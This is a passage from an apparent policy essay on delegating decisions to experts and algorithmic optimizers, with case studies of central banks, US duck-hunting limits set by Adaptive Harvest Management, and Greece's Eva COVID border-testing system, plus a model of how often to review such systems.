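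His example is an independent tax authority. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, whether to encourage saving or home ownership, and how to share the burden between rich and poor. Experts would design the details. Congress could give them limited powers of their own, or vote yes or no on their whole package. Congress had already used this kind of vote to close military bases, which it had struggled to do while each member could defend a base at home.

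Blinder attaches democratic conditions to delegation. Congress must be able to take the power back, and elected politicians must choose the agency's basic goals and appoint its leaders. The agency must explain its decisions, and politicians must be able to reverse them, though only in extreme circumstances. He would demand much more openness from the tax authority than the Federal Reserve offered at the time.

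The plan could make some political choices more visible. Blinder complains that Congress answers questions about fairness only indirectly, through many inconsistent tax provisions, and he hopes that an explicit statement of goals would increase accountability. An optimizer needs such a statement even more than a committee does, because its programmers must give every goal a numerical weight. Unless legislators decide how much a euro for a poor household counts relative to a euro for a rich one, programmers will have to make that choice.

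Blinder admits that his model fits badly where a policy mainly creates winners and losers. Interest groups press hardest on such policies, which is a reason to let experts decide. But choosing who should lose is a value judgment, so there is also a reason to leave the decision to politicians. He calls this a "genuine dilemma" and expects societies to muddle through case by case.

His critics accept the comparison between monetary policy and other fields but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Bank on Democracy*, a 1999 reply, Sheri Berman and Kathleen McNamara argue that short-term thinking and powerful lobbies affect many areas of policy. They suggest that anyone who would not hand social security or welfare reform to technocrats has no special reason to hand them monetary policy.

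### Tucker's tests, applied to home care

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposes stricter tests for when a democracy may legitimately insulate an agency from day-to-day politics. He does not consider expertise alone a sufficient reason.

Suppose a council has 1,000 hours of home care to give out each week. An optimizer divides them among elderly and disabled residents to prevent as many emergency hospital admissions as possible.

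| Tucker's test, in brief | Interest rates | Home-care hours |
|---|---|---|
| Can the legislature set a goal that others can monitor? | Yes, an inflation target | Partly. Officials can count admissions, but not dignity or relief for families |
| Are public preferences about the goal fairly stable? | Largely | Doubtful, since people disagree about who should come first |
| Would politicians struggle to keep a commitment? | Yes, if the inflation model is right | Sometimes, as when a family plans its work around promised hours |
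| Do experts, including some outside the agency, expect the instrument to work? | Generally, though with long delays | Only if good local evidence exists |
| Can the agency avoid major choices about distribution and values? | Disputed | No, because it decides who gets care |

The last row shows the most serious problem. Suppose an hour of care for an older resident prevents twice as many admissions as an hour for a disabled 30-year-old. If that ratio holds no matter how many hours each group receives, the optimizer gives all 1,000 hours to the older group. The council has then made a drastic choice between the two groups, perhaps without realizing it, even though nobody changed the objective and the model may be perfectly accurate.

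Tucker also wants the legislature to have committees that can oversee the agency and judge whether the whole regime works. He wants the law to define the agency's purpose, powers and procedures, and to settle in advance what happens in an emergency. He thinks the agency should publish the principles that guide its discretion and enough information for outsiders to check its work.

The home-care optimizer can still be legitimate even though it fails these tests, because they concern insulation from elected politicians. The council can delegate the calculation to the software while keeping full authority over the software and the political decisions. For example, it could guarantee every eligible resident a minimum number of hours, let the optimizer distribute the rest, and change the guarantee at any meeting.

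### Asset purchases, vague mandates and capture

Interest rate cuts have always helped borrowers and hurt savers. Quantitative easing made such unequal effects harder to ignore, because when a central bank buys bonds, it tends to raise the prices of bonds and other assets, which benefits the people who own them. If all assets rise by 10 percent, a household with £1 million in assets gains £100,000 and a household with £10,000 gains £1,000. The gap between them grows by £99,000, although their shares of total wealth stay the same.

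Selling the bonds causes disputes too. According to LBC's *Central banks face 'serious challenge' from populism, says Bank of England boss*, Reform UK argues that the sales impose significant losses on taxpayers. The party wants to change how the Bank operates but says it would keep the Bank independent.

Defenders of asset purchases can answer that a deeper recession would also have hurt poorer people, through unemployment, and that elected governments can compensate the losers through taxes and benefits. The second point is a good defence of a central bank if the government does compensate them. It fails for an optimizer that allocates benefits, because the optimizer runs the system that was supposed to make up for unfairness elsewhere.

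Another criticism is that the goals leave too much open. Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue "maximum employment" and "stable prices". An article in The New York Review of Books points out that these terms are so vague that officials have considerable leeway in interpreting them. Britain's numerical target is tighter, but it doesn't settle how quickly inflation should return to 2 percent or how many jobs may be lost to get it there. ABC Money reports that the Bank of England has said its remit can allow almost complete discretion when inflation is near the target and shocks are small. Committee members who agree on every forecast may still vote differently because they give unemployment different weight.

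The remaining worry is *capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it deals with most. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's Governor, acknowledged in a 2026 speech that some critics think central banks are too close to financial interests. He replied that a central bank's legitimacy comes from "a parliamentary delegation", and that it must communicate openly and remain accountable, LBC reports. This explains who authorized the Bank to act, but not whose advice it follows. Published minutes and outside committee members guard against capture more directly. A council could likewise publish its optimizer's code and have someone other than the supplier test it.

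### The Federal Reserve in court

All of this assumes that politicians leave the experts in place. Members of the US Federal Reserve's Board of Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Donald Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud. Cook denies the allegations and says they were a pretext for removing her because she would not give in to pressure over interest rates.

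The Supreme Court had already hinted that it would treat the Federal Reserve as a special case. In May 2025 it let Trump's dismissals of officials at two other agencies stand while their lawsuits continued, but it called the central bank "uniquely structured", according to Today Headline's *Supreme Court gives Trump unprecedented power to fire regulators*.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Cook could stay in office while her case continued. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Trump had not given her the procedural protections the law required, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026). He reasoned that without them the president could remove a governor at any time and for any reason. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the allegations were true and whether they would justify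 dismissal.

The same day, the Court upheld Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Its six conservative justices overturned a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal, as AP's *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) explains, but the Federal Reserve kept its exception.

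A president can also change the central bank's leadership by waiting for terms to end. When Jerome Powell's term as chair ended in May 2026, Kevin Warsh took over, although Powell remained a governor. Staggered terms slow such changes but do not prevent them. Blinder regarded political appointment as a source of the bank's legitimacy.

The Slaughter ruling does more damage to Blinder's wider plan. He proposed a tax authority whose members the president could remove only for cause, a protection US courts would now probably reject. Congress can still write an optimizer's objective and permitted actions into a statute. But outside the Federal Reserve, it can no longer count on being able to stop a president who wants different results from firing the officials who run the system.

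## US duck-hunting limits, set by an optimizer since 1995

Each year the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which manages migratory birds, sets the length of the duck-hunting season and the number of ducks each hunter may shoot in a day. Since 1995 it has made the main decision with a procedure called *Adaptive Harvest Management*. This procedure is a policy optimizer in the strict sense, unlike the Bank of England's committee, because a calculation picks the limits. Until 2026 the Service also published each year's limits in draft and took public comments before they became law, so every version of the policy went through a review.

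Congress lets the Secretary of the Interior set hunting limits under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918, with "due regard" to matters such as the birds' abundance, economic value and breeding habits. The limits must also comply with treaties that confine hunting to between 1 September and 10 March, and to 107 days for any species. The Secretary has delegated the job to the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which divides most of the country into four *flyways* (Atlantic, Mississippi, Central and Pacific) that roughly follow the main migration routes. Each state sends one member to its Flyway Council, which advises the Service on limits.

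### How the procedure chooses a season

*Adaptive management* means managing something while testing rival ideas about how it works. Biologists have long disagreed, for example, about whether hunters add to the number of ducks that die each year or mostly kill ducks that would have died anyway. Managers turn each view into a model, set a hunting season, and then check which model better predicted the next count of birds.

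The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) lists four components: a few packages of hunting rules, a set of population models, a weight for how much managers trust each model, and an objective. For mallards, which make up a large part of the American duck harvest, the objective is to maximize the number of birds hunters take over the long run. That requires keeping the population healthy enough to hunt in later years.

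The table below lists the packages for the Mississippi Flyway. The last column gives the Service's predictions for mallards that breed in the middle of the continent.

| Package | Season | Ducks per hunter per day | Mallards among them | Share of adult male mallards shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | None | 0 | 0 | 0.9% (by hunters in Canada) |
| Restrictive | 30 days | 3 | 2 | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 days | 6 | 4 | 9.4% |
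| Liberal | 60 days | 6 | 4 | 11.1% |

The weights follow Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs when evidence arrives. If model $i$ has weight $w_i$ and predicts $\hat{N}_i$ birds, and the survey then finds $y$ birds with standard error $s$, the new weight is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i L_i}{\sum_j w_j L_j}, \qquad L_i = \exp\left(-\frac{(y-\hat{N}_i)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ measures how well model $i$'s prediction fits the survey count, and the formula assumes that all the error comes from the survey and follows a bell curve. Suppose two models start with equal weight and predict 7.0 and 6.0 million birds. The survey finds 6.6 million, with a standard error of 0.3 million. The first model missed by 0.4 million, so its $L$ is 0.41. The second missed by 0.6 million, so its $L$ is 0.14. The first model's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.75, and a second year with the same misses would raise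 it to about 0.90.

The procedure must then choose a package, and the best choice for this year may leave too few birds for later years. An invented example that looks only ten years ahead shows the trade-off. With 5 million mallards, a liberal season might give hunters 0.6 million birds now and 9.0 million over the following decade. A restrictive season might give them 0.3 million now but 9.5 million later, because more birds are left to breed. The restrictive season is better, with a total harvest of 9.8 million against 9.6 million. With 8 million mallards, sparing birds adds less to later harvests because they compete for the same nesting places. A liberal season might then yield 1.0 million now and 11.0 million later, against 0.5 million and 11.2 million for a restrictive one. The liberal season is now better, with a total of 12.0 million against 11.7 million.

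*Stochastic dynamic programming* makes this comparison for every possible situation. In symbols,

$$V_t(x) = \max_{a} \; E\left[H(x,a) + V_{t+1}(x')\right]$$

where $x$ is the present state (chiefly the number of mallards and the number of prairie ponds, where many ducks breed), $a$ is a package, $H$ is the number of birds shot this season, and $x'$ is next year's state. $V$ is the largest total harvest that hunters can expect from then on. The $E$ averages over the weather and other chance events. The computer starts from a distant final year, where there is no future to protect, and works backwards to the present.

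The Service publishes the result as a table with one package for each combination of mallard and pond counts, so anybody with the survey figures can look up what the optimizer prescribes. This last step is easier to check than in most systems that learn from data, although checking the models behind the table takes a specialist.

### From competing models to one

The original method used several competing models. For the 2001 season, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2001) used four weighted models for mid-continent mallards and eight equally weighted ones for eastern mallards.

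The protocols that now set the general duck seasons no longer weigh competing models against each other. Seasons in the Mississippi and Central flyways are based on a single integrated model of mid-continent mallards, which combines surveys with hunters' reports of numbered leg bands. Pacific Flyway seasons are based on western mallards, and Atlantic Flyway seasons on four other species, including wood ducks. For these birds, the Service fits one type of growth model separately to each population. The separate protocols for black ducks and northern pintails also use one model each. Bayesian statistics update the models' parameters every year. The old dispute about hunting deaths is now expressed as uncertainty about a parameter's value, which is probably harder for a council member to follow than a shift in weight from one named theory to another.

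Updating can correct experts' predictions. In 2002 the Service lengthened the span of dates open to hunters, which an earlier analysis had suggested would raise the share of mid-continent mallards shot by about 2 percentage points. The estimate from data up to 2023 is 0.4 points, though the Service warns that only a proper experiment could settle the figure. The Service has learned much less about its moderate and restrictive packages. It has had liberal seasons for these mallards since at least 1998, so its predictions for the current versions of the other two packages still rest on old data and assumptions.

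### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

For the 2025 season, the Service used its spring 2024 survey, which found 6.61 million mid-continent mallards and 5.16 million ponds. The table prescribed a liberal season for those counts. With about the same number of ponds, the table would have prescribed a moderate season at 5 million mallards, a restrictive one between 4 and 4.75 million, and a closed one at 3.75 million.

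The Service used to set the autumn season after that year's spring survey. Under a plan adopted in 2013, it moved the decision to the previous autumn, so each season now depends on a count more than a year old. Simulations suggested that the delay would not greatly reduce the optimizer's performance.

In the count used for the 2026 season, mallard numbers were similar, at 6.6 million, but their habitat shrank, with ponds down 19 percent in a year to 4.2 million (Wildfowl, 2025). The mallard figure covers the main survey area, which differs slightly from the area the optimizer uses. The season report again indicated liberal packages in all four flyways, according to Outdoor News (2025). The Maryland Department of Natural Resources lists 60 days and six birds as the optimal choice for the Atlantic Flyway.

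In spring 2026 the survey found only 5.9 million mallards, the fewest in over 30 years, according to a release from the conservation group Ducks Unlimited that HuntingLife (2026) reprinted. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* still predicts liberal seasons for 2027–28, and its panelists blame drought and lost wetlands for the decline. A liberal season would fit the published table for 2025, which prescribes one for 5.75 million mallards if there are at least 3.5 million ponds. But the Service calculated in 2024 that its strategy would produce an average of 7.79 million mallards if the model was accurate. Either dry years or a fault in the model could explain a run of lower counts, so outsiders have good reason to keep examining the model.

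### How the states changed the rules of the optimizer

The Service and the states made maximizing the harvest the objective without being told to by Congress, much as Scheuerman's theory predicts when a legislature describes its goals loosely. The formula for mallards gives no direct value to watching ducks. Congress has, however, changed the options the optimizer can choose from. In 2019 it moved the latest closing date for duck seasons to 31 January, and the Service changed every package to match.

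The Flyway Councils have also narrowed the optimizer's options. In 2003 they asked the Service to rule out closed seasons whenever there were at least 5.5 million mid-continent mallards (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2006). The Service agreed because its biologists judged closures above that level unnecessary for a sustainable harvest. That year it also dropped a fourth open-season package, "very restrictive", at the Councils' request.

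In 2008, the Service stopped counting Alaskan mallards as part of the mid-continent population, so it needed a new threshold for the smaller total. Its biologists first subtracted the number of Alaskan mallards in 1985 from the old threshold, which gave 5.25 million. Simulations showed that this threshold would make closed seasons 70 percent more frequent in the Mississippi and Central flyways. The Service chose 4.75 million instead, which kept the strategy's expected performance about the same.

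Either number could look like a technical correction. The first kept the old biological benchmark, while the second kept the results hunters had come to expect. The Service also had a biological argument for the second, because Alaska's mallards had increased since 1985. But someone who saw only the new figure in a table could not have known that it determined how often hunters would lose a season.

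The objective can include fairness, as it does for black ducks. The United States and Canada want to share these birds equally, so the calculation penalizes any pair of national limits that would give one country more than half the harvest. In 2022 the managers found that the penalty would restrict American hunters even when Canada's limits were at their most generous. They thought this went against the original intention and suspended the penalty in such cases when calculating limits for three seasons, while officials from both countries began to renegotiate it.

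Even interested hunters can struggle to see such choices. In a forum thread called *Adaptive Management Report*, one hunter quoted the count of 0.79 million black ducks in eastern Canada from the report for the 2026 season. He asked how the same count could justify a "liberal" season in Canada and a "moderate" one in the United States. Another hunter pointed to the agreement to share the birds. The labels are also misleading, because "moderate" is the most generous package the United States can choose for black ducks.

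For 2025–26 the Service adopted a new model for northern pintails and a higher limit of up to three birds a day, although Wildfowl put the 2025 population 41 percent below its long-term average. A hunter in the same thread suspected that the limit rose because the model had changed, not because the population was healthier. The suspicion is reasonable, since the Councils had asked for both the model and the limit to be reconsidered. Under a condition the Service set, it must review the strategy before making it permanent, after three seasons with a three-bird limit and two years for analysis.

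### From four documents a year to a memorandum

The Service used to set hunting limits each year through *notice-and-comment rulemaking*, the usual US procedure in which an agency proposes a rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. This took at least four documents. The first gave the schedule and early proposals, the second proposed the federal limits, the third set them after public comment, and the fourth wrote each state's chosen dates into federal law. For the 2025–26 season, the four documents were dated 21 January, 24 April, 18 August and 25 August 2025, according to FR Tracker, a website that lists federal rulemaking documents.

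These regulations expired when the season ended. The last of the four documents, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Migratory Bird Hunting; 2025–26 Seasons for Certain Migratory Game Birds* (2025), restates that nobody may take these birds unless annual regulations allow it. If the Service had missed its deadline, hunting could not legally have begun. From 2018 to 2025, the final rule appeared on average only seven days before the season opened.

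The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service replaced this process on 31 August 2026. Under its *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), it will set federal limits in a memorandum every three years, by the end of February. It will still run the duck optimizer every year. If that or any other *decision framework* (a fixed procedure for turning data into limits) prescribes a change, the Service will issue a new memorandum sooner. Each memorandum opens a comment period of at least 30 days. The first memorandum covers the seasons from 2026–27 to 2028–29, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026).

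The Service argues that yearly rulemaking added little, because it followed the frameworks anyway. It reports that since 1995 neither it nor the Councils have recommended departing from the prescription for the general duck season. That record is weak evidence of restraint, at least for the two central flyways, because the optimizer has prescribed the season hunters like best there for more than 25 years and nobody has had to enforce an unpopular prescription.

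The Service lists two departures from its frameworks for individual species. In 2002 and 2003, after record low counts and a poor breeding forecast, it set stricter limits on pintails than their framework prescribed, and then revised the framework. In 2022–23 it did the same for a population of Canada geese in the Atlantic Flyway. The pandemic had stopped the 2020 and 2021 counts, and the new estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 92,000 to 235,000 pairs.

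The new process keeps this one-sided flexibility. In an urgent case the Service can tighten limits through the memorandum, with an explanation, but to set limits looser than the prescription it must start a rulemaking to revise the framework. The asymmetry makes sense for wildlife, because hunters can recover from a season that was too short more easily than a small duck population can from one that was too long.

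### Objections and the agency's answers

On 26 June 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026), initially expecting no opposition, issued the change as a *direct final rule*, which takes effect automatically unless someone sends a serious objection. The Service called the change "noncontroversial" and ordinary notice and comment "unnecessary", but published a matching proposed rule the same day in case objections arrived.

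Twenty-eight individuals and organizations sent comments, including all four Flyway Councils and 14 states. Most welcomed a faster process, but everyone except two opponents of hunting objected to the three-year cycle. They complained that the Service had not coordinated that part of the plan with the Councils or assessed its consequences, its costs and benefits, or its compliance with environmental law.

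The Service kept the three-year cycle, answering that it would still decide on harvest levels every year and publish any change that the frameworks prescribed. This addresses the worry that limits might go out of date, but it doesn't explain why the Service chose three years without first working out the effects with the states. On environmental law, the Service relied on its 2013 impact statement, which had already recommended leaving the duck packages unchanged for at least five years at a time.

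The Service conceded two practical points. In its draft, it had questioned how often its regulations committee needed to meet, but the final rule keeps two meetings a year. About six states have no process of their own for setting seasons and depend on federal publication. The Service had offered to keep publishing for them for three years, and now promises to do so for as long as they need it.

Some commenters wanted an economic analysis whenever the Service proposed to change a decision framework. The Service refused, arguing that only the decisions made under a framework have economic effects. The same argument would also apply to the engineer who replaced the parking model, because drivers paid nothing extra until the next Monday. The Service will analyse the economic effects every three years and whenever it changes the duck packages.

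The savings are modest for hunting that the Service links to $2.7 billion in economic activity: about $80,000 a year in printing, at least half of the staff workload, and 200 hours of managers' time. Earlier publication is a greater benefit because, from 2027, hunters and states should know the federal limits six months before the season instead of a week.

### What the public can still contest

The new process protects the permitted actions well. The Service wrote the duck packages, the part of the policy that matters most to hunters, into its regulations and must leave them unchanged for at least five years. To change them, it must publish a proposed rule, take comments and publish a final rule. It also needs a rulemaking to open a season on any species that nobody could legally hunt in 2024–25. The Councils and the Service's committee still hold public meetings every year, and the surveys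 remain public.

The model has weaker protection. The Service says it can adopt "technical updates" to a framework by notice, after the Councils and its committee support them and the public has had a chance to comment. Its examples include replacing entire models. It replaced the one that predicts the mid-continent mallard population in 2020, and those for mourning doves in three regions in 2023 and 2024. A new model can change the prescribed season from moderate to liberal, so the Service could loosen limits by replacing the model, without the rulemaking it promises for looser limits.

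Opponents might have legal recourse, because the new regulation requires the Service to publish decision frameworks not found in existing law "as a final rule", and it defines a framework as including its models. But in its explanation of the regulation, the Service writes "final rule or notice" instead, so a court may have to decide which wording governs a new duck model.

Public comments also have less power to change the yearly limits. Under the old process, people commented on a proposal, and the Service had to answer them before finishing the rule. Now they comment on limits the Service has already set, and it may wait until a later notice to answer the objections it rejects. The timing was worse in 2026, when the Service planned to release the memorandum by 31 August and take comments for 30 days, although the first hunting seasons could open on 1 September.

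In years without a new memorandum, there may be no comment period. The Service has to issue a memorandum early only if the frameworks prescribe a change. If a faulty model kept prescribing the same liberal season while the mallard population shrank, its output would not trigger a new review. The Service could instead open a comment period whenever the mallard count fell well below the model's prediction, whatever season the optimizer prescribed. A bad result would then trigger the review, as it does with the Bank of England's open letter.

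The largest loss is that the limits no longer expire each year. The Service gives the three-year schedule only in its explanation; under the regulation itself, it "may" update the memorandum. If it issues nothing by the end of February, the previous limits stay in force indefinitely. When the pandemic cancelled the main waterfowl survey in 2020 and 2021, the Service had to estimate the missing counts and publish new rules before anyone could hunt. If the survey were cancelled again, a 60-day season could now continue without anyone making a new decision.

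## Greek border testing in 2020, and the welfare cost of waiting

Infection rates among tourists can change within days, whereas mallard numbers change slowly enough for a government to set hunting limits once a year. In the summer of 2020, Greece used a policy optimizer called Eva to choose each night which of the next day's arrivals to test for COVID-19. Its designers have since estimated how many more infected travellers would have entered the country if Greece had acted nine days later. Their work helps to show the harm of delaying a policy so that overseers can review it.

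Greece decided to reopen its borders on 1 July because its economy could not bear a longer closure, according to Hamsa Bastani, a designer of the testing system, in WBUR's *How Greece used AI to reopen its borders and curb COVID* (2022). Another designer, Kimon Drakopoulos, had emailed Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis to offer advice and got a reply within hours, according to The Living Library's *Greece used AI to curb COVID*. Greece relied on PCR tests, which need specialized laboratory machines, and new machines took three to six months to arrive. In peak season it could test only about one in six arriving households. The government had first planned to test travellers at random.

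### How Eva chose whom to test

At least 24 hours before arrival, one member of each household filled in a form giving their country, region, age group and gender. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes how Eva used these forms to select travellers for testing at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November 2020. Those selected gave a sample on arrival and isolated for a day or two until the result came.

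The software sorted travellers into *types*, usually one for each country. Once a week it looked for regions where travellers tested positive notably more often than others from the same country. If Madrid stood out, for example, the software would replace "Spain" with two types, "Madrid" and "Spain except Madrid". It used LASSO, a statistical method that discards features that add little to a prediction. Age and gender never produced a separate type, probably because one person's form covered a whole household.

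The next step was to estimate each type's *prevalence*, the share of its travellers who were infected. Only about 2 travellers in 1,000 tested positive, so the raw results were unreliable for small countries. One positive result among 100 travellers would suggest a prevalence of 1 percent, five times the typical figure, and no positives would suggest zero. On 1 September, estimates based on raw results had a larger average error than assuming nobody was infected.

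Eva therefore used *empirical Bayes* estimation, which pulls each type's result towards an average. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, give a formula equivalent to

$$\hat r_k = \frac{S}{S+n_k}\,\bar r + \frac{n_k}{S+n_k}\cdot\frac{x_k}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of recent tests on type $k$, $x_k$ is the number of positives, and $\bar r$ is the average prevalence across types. $S$ sets how much weight the average gets. The method is "empirical" because it calculates $\bar r$ and $S$ from the test results, where a traditional Bayesian would rely on expert judgment.

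Suppose $\bar r$ is 0.2 percent and $S$ is 300. A type with 1 positive in 100 tests gets an estimate of 0.4 percent, because 100 tests are weak evidence. A type with 27 positives in 2,700 tests has the same raw rate but gets an estimate of 0.92 percent.

The designers preferred this method partly because officials could follow it. They compared it with gradient boosting, a popular machine-learning method, by adding one invented positive case from one country to 67,154 real results. Gradient boosting then cut its estimate for an apparently unrelated country by 81 percent and raised another country's about sixfold. The estimate that fell had been high enough to start a discussion about restricting travel, and no official could have explained the drop.

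### Exploring and exploiting

Eva used a *contextual bandit* algorithm to choose which travellers to test. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts. The gambler can *exploit* what she knows by playing the machine that has paid best so far, or *explore* by trying another that may be better. "Contextual" means the algorithm also uses information about each case, such as where a traveller comes from.

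At the border, exploiting meant testing the types with the highest estimated prevalence. If Eva had only done that, it would soon have had no recent results for many other types, and an outbreak among them could have gone unnoticed. It therefore gave each type a score that rose with both estimated prevalence and uncertainty. In simplified form, the score $\lambda_k$ solves

$$\lambda_k = (1-\gamma)\,\hat r_k + \gamma\,E[\max(\lambda_k, r_k)]$$

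where $r_k$ is the type's unknown true prevalence and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future benefits count. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and two types both have an estimated prevalence of 0.2 percent. If that figure is certain for one type, its score is also 0.2 percent. If the other type's true prevalence is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4 percent, its score is about 0.27 percent. Testing it may reveal a dangerous group, and if the group turns out to be safe, later tests can go elsewhere.

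Eva had to assign a whole day's tests at once, and results took 24 to 48 hours. A traveler type with a high score and uncertain prevalence could therefore have received thousands of tests before the first result arrived. To prevent this, Eva recalculated the type's score after assigning each test, as if the expected result had come in. This left the estimated prevalence unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so the next test could go to another type.

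The designers checked the effect with data from 1 September. Without the adjustment, the algorithm would have tested more than half the travellers of a type with 0.54 infections per 1,000, but only about 30 percent of a type with 2.89 per 1,000. With the adjustment, it tested nearly all travellers of the riskier type and very few of the safer one.

From late August, about 40 percent of tests went to travellers whom an algorithm would not have tested if it had targeted only the highest estimated risk. These exploratory tests lowered the average estimated prevalence among tested travellers by roughly 20 percent, so most went to groups of medium risk. Still, travellers with a lower estimated risk had to isolate so that Greece could learn about others like them. Some officials at first thought such tests wasteful. The designers showed them charts of the uncertainty around each estimate to explain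 that a type of traveller with few test results might be riskier than estimated.

### Who approved what

| Part of the policy | Who decided | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence estimates and choice of travellers | Eva | Daily |
| Traveller types | Eva | Weekly |
| Number of tests at each point of entry | General Secretariat of Public Health | During the summer, as needed |
| Countries whose travellers needed a negative test before arrival | COVID-19 taskforce and prime minister's office, advised by Eva | Case by case, with a week's notice |

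Ministers set out the screening and data collection in a joint decision of 28 June 2020. Lawyers, epidemiologists and data protection officers helped design the form, which left out questions, such as occupation, that might have improved the predictions but seemed too invasive. A national committee of experts approved *group testing*, in which a laboratory tests samples from five people together, but rejected larger groups and rapid tests because it doubted their accuracy. Border agents could also test people whom Eva had not selected, but they tested only 0.6 percent of arrivals this way.

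Officials kept more control over *grey-listing*, the requirement that travellers from a country show a negative test before arrival. An estimated prevalence of 0.5 percent typically started a discussion, but officials did not want a fixed cut-off because they wanted to weigh other factors too. This left a diplomatically sensitive decision to officials, but outsiders could not check a grey-listing against a published rule, the way a hunter can check the duck season against the Service's table.

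Greece got daily updates while officials kept control of test numbers, test methods and travel restrictions, which partly resolves van Kersbergen's dilemma. But in Bastani and colleagues' account, ministers, officials and expert advisers gave all the approvals, and parliament played no part. This fits Scheuerman's view that speed favours the executive.

Outside scrutiny came too late to affect Eva. The system ran for 88 days, and *Nature* published the evaluation on 22 September 2021, almost eleven months after the system stopped. Only the review inside the government was fast enough to change the policy, because the designers met a committee of scientists and policymakers twice a week.

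### What the evaluation found

To measure Eva's benefit, the designers had to estimate how many infections other policies would have found by testing different people. They used *inverse propensity weighting*, which adjusts the real results for how likely each policy was to test each type of traveler. If Eva tested 80 percent of a type and found 8 infections, a random policy that tested 20 percent of that type would be expected to find 2.

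The comparison policies had the same number of tests at each point of entry. One tested travellers at random. The others favoured travellers from countries with high publicly reported cases per head, deaths per head, or test positivity rates.

| Alternative policy | Infections found in August and September, as a share of Eva's | Eva's advantage in August and September | Eva's advantage in October |
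|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% | 1.85 times | 1.36 times |
| Cases per head | 69.0% | 1.45 times | 1.09 times |
| Deaths per head | 72.7% | 1.37 times | 1.13 times |
| Share of positive tests | 79.7% | 1.25 times | 1.14 times |

Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) gives the same main figures for the version in *Nature*. Eva's advantage shrank in October because fewer tourists came and Greece could test 31 percent of them, up from 18 percent. Targeting matters less when a country can test a larger share of its visitors, and it would not matter at all if the country could test everyone.

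Eva's designers evaluated their own system, and they counted infections found at the border rather than illnesses prevented in Greece. They acknowledge in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta) that random testing is a weak benchmark. The comparison with public statistics is more demanding, but it does not isolate the value of speed, because Eva also had results from actual travellers, who differed from the general population. German visitors, for example, were younger than German adults as a whole. Measuring the value of daily updates would have required comparing Eva with an otherwise identical system that updated weekly or monthly.

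The designers' estimate for grey-listing comes closer to measuring the harm from delay. Public case counts most often trailed prevalence among travellers by nine days, so the designers compared what Greece did with grey-listing the same countries nine days later. They estimated that acting earlier kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7 percent of the number Eva caught in the peak season. The estimate depends on models of how many people would have come without the restriction and how many of them would have been infected.

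A week after grey-listing, arrivals from the affected countries were on average 39 percent lower, and prevalence 44 percent lower, than the models predicted without it. Together these figures imply about two-thirds fewer infected arrivals. But if 0.5 percent of travellers were infected, 995 of every 1,000 people who stayed at home because of the rule would have been uninfected. The 6.7 percent figure leaves out their cancelled holidays and the income Greek hotels lost, so it overstates the net cost of waiting nine days.

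### A rule for the best update interval

Waiting lets a policy go out of date, but checking every change takes money and time. A simple model can find the best compromise. Suppose the ideal setting, such as the best parking price, moves up or down at random each day. Its expected squared distance from where it started then grows in proportion to the time that has passed. If the harm is proportional to the squared distance between the ideal and actual settings, the expected loss is $vs$ per day when the last update was $s$ days ago, where $v$ measures how fast that loss grows.

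Over an interval of $T$ days, the loss rises steadily from 0 to $vT$ and averages $vT/2$. If officials must review each update at a cost of $c$, the reviews add $c/T$ per day. The total daily cost is

$$C(T) = \frac{vT}{2} + \frac{c}{T}$$

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest where the two effects balance:

$$\frac{dC}{dT} = \frac{v}{2} - \frac{c}{T^2} = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{v}}$$

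If $v$ is €100 and a review costs €20,000, the best interval is 20 days, at a total cost of €2,000 a day. Yearly review would cost about €18,300 a day, almost all from outdated settings, while daily review would cost €20,050, almost all for the reviewers. Moderate errors in the interval matter much less, since reviewing every 10 or 40 days costs €2,500 a day.

Each layer of a policy can have its own review interval. The best value of a parameter may change quickly, and software can check it cheaply. A change in the objective needs public debate, but people's goals usually change slowly. If reviewing the objective cost €200,000 and $v$ were only €0.40, the best interval would be 1,000 days, a little under three years.

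Better review tools can make a policy more current and easier to oversee. If an automated test of each version cut the review cost from €20,000 to €5,000, the best interval would fall to 10 days and the total cost to €1,000 a day.

A delay before an update takes effect adds a separate cost. If a setting is already $d$ days old when it takes effect, the policy loses an extra $vd$ a day, however often officials update it. If $v$ is €100, a week's notice costs €700 a day.

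### What the model leaves out

In the model, every update is an improvement, but in practice some do harm that a reviewer would have prevented. Suppose the city lets its optimizer update every day without prior approval, and on average one update in 500 contains a fault that costs €5,000 a day until a reviewer finds it. The expected daily cost of faults then rises by €10 with each day since the last review. By the same formula, the city should review the system about every 63 days, at a total cost of about €630 a day, compared with €2,000 a day for approving each update in advance.

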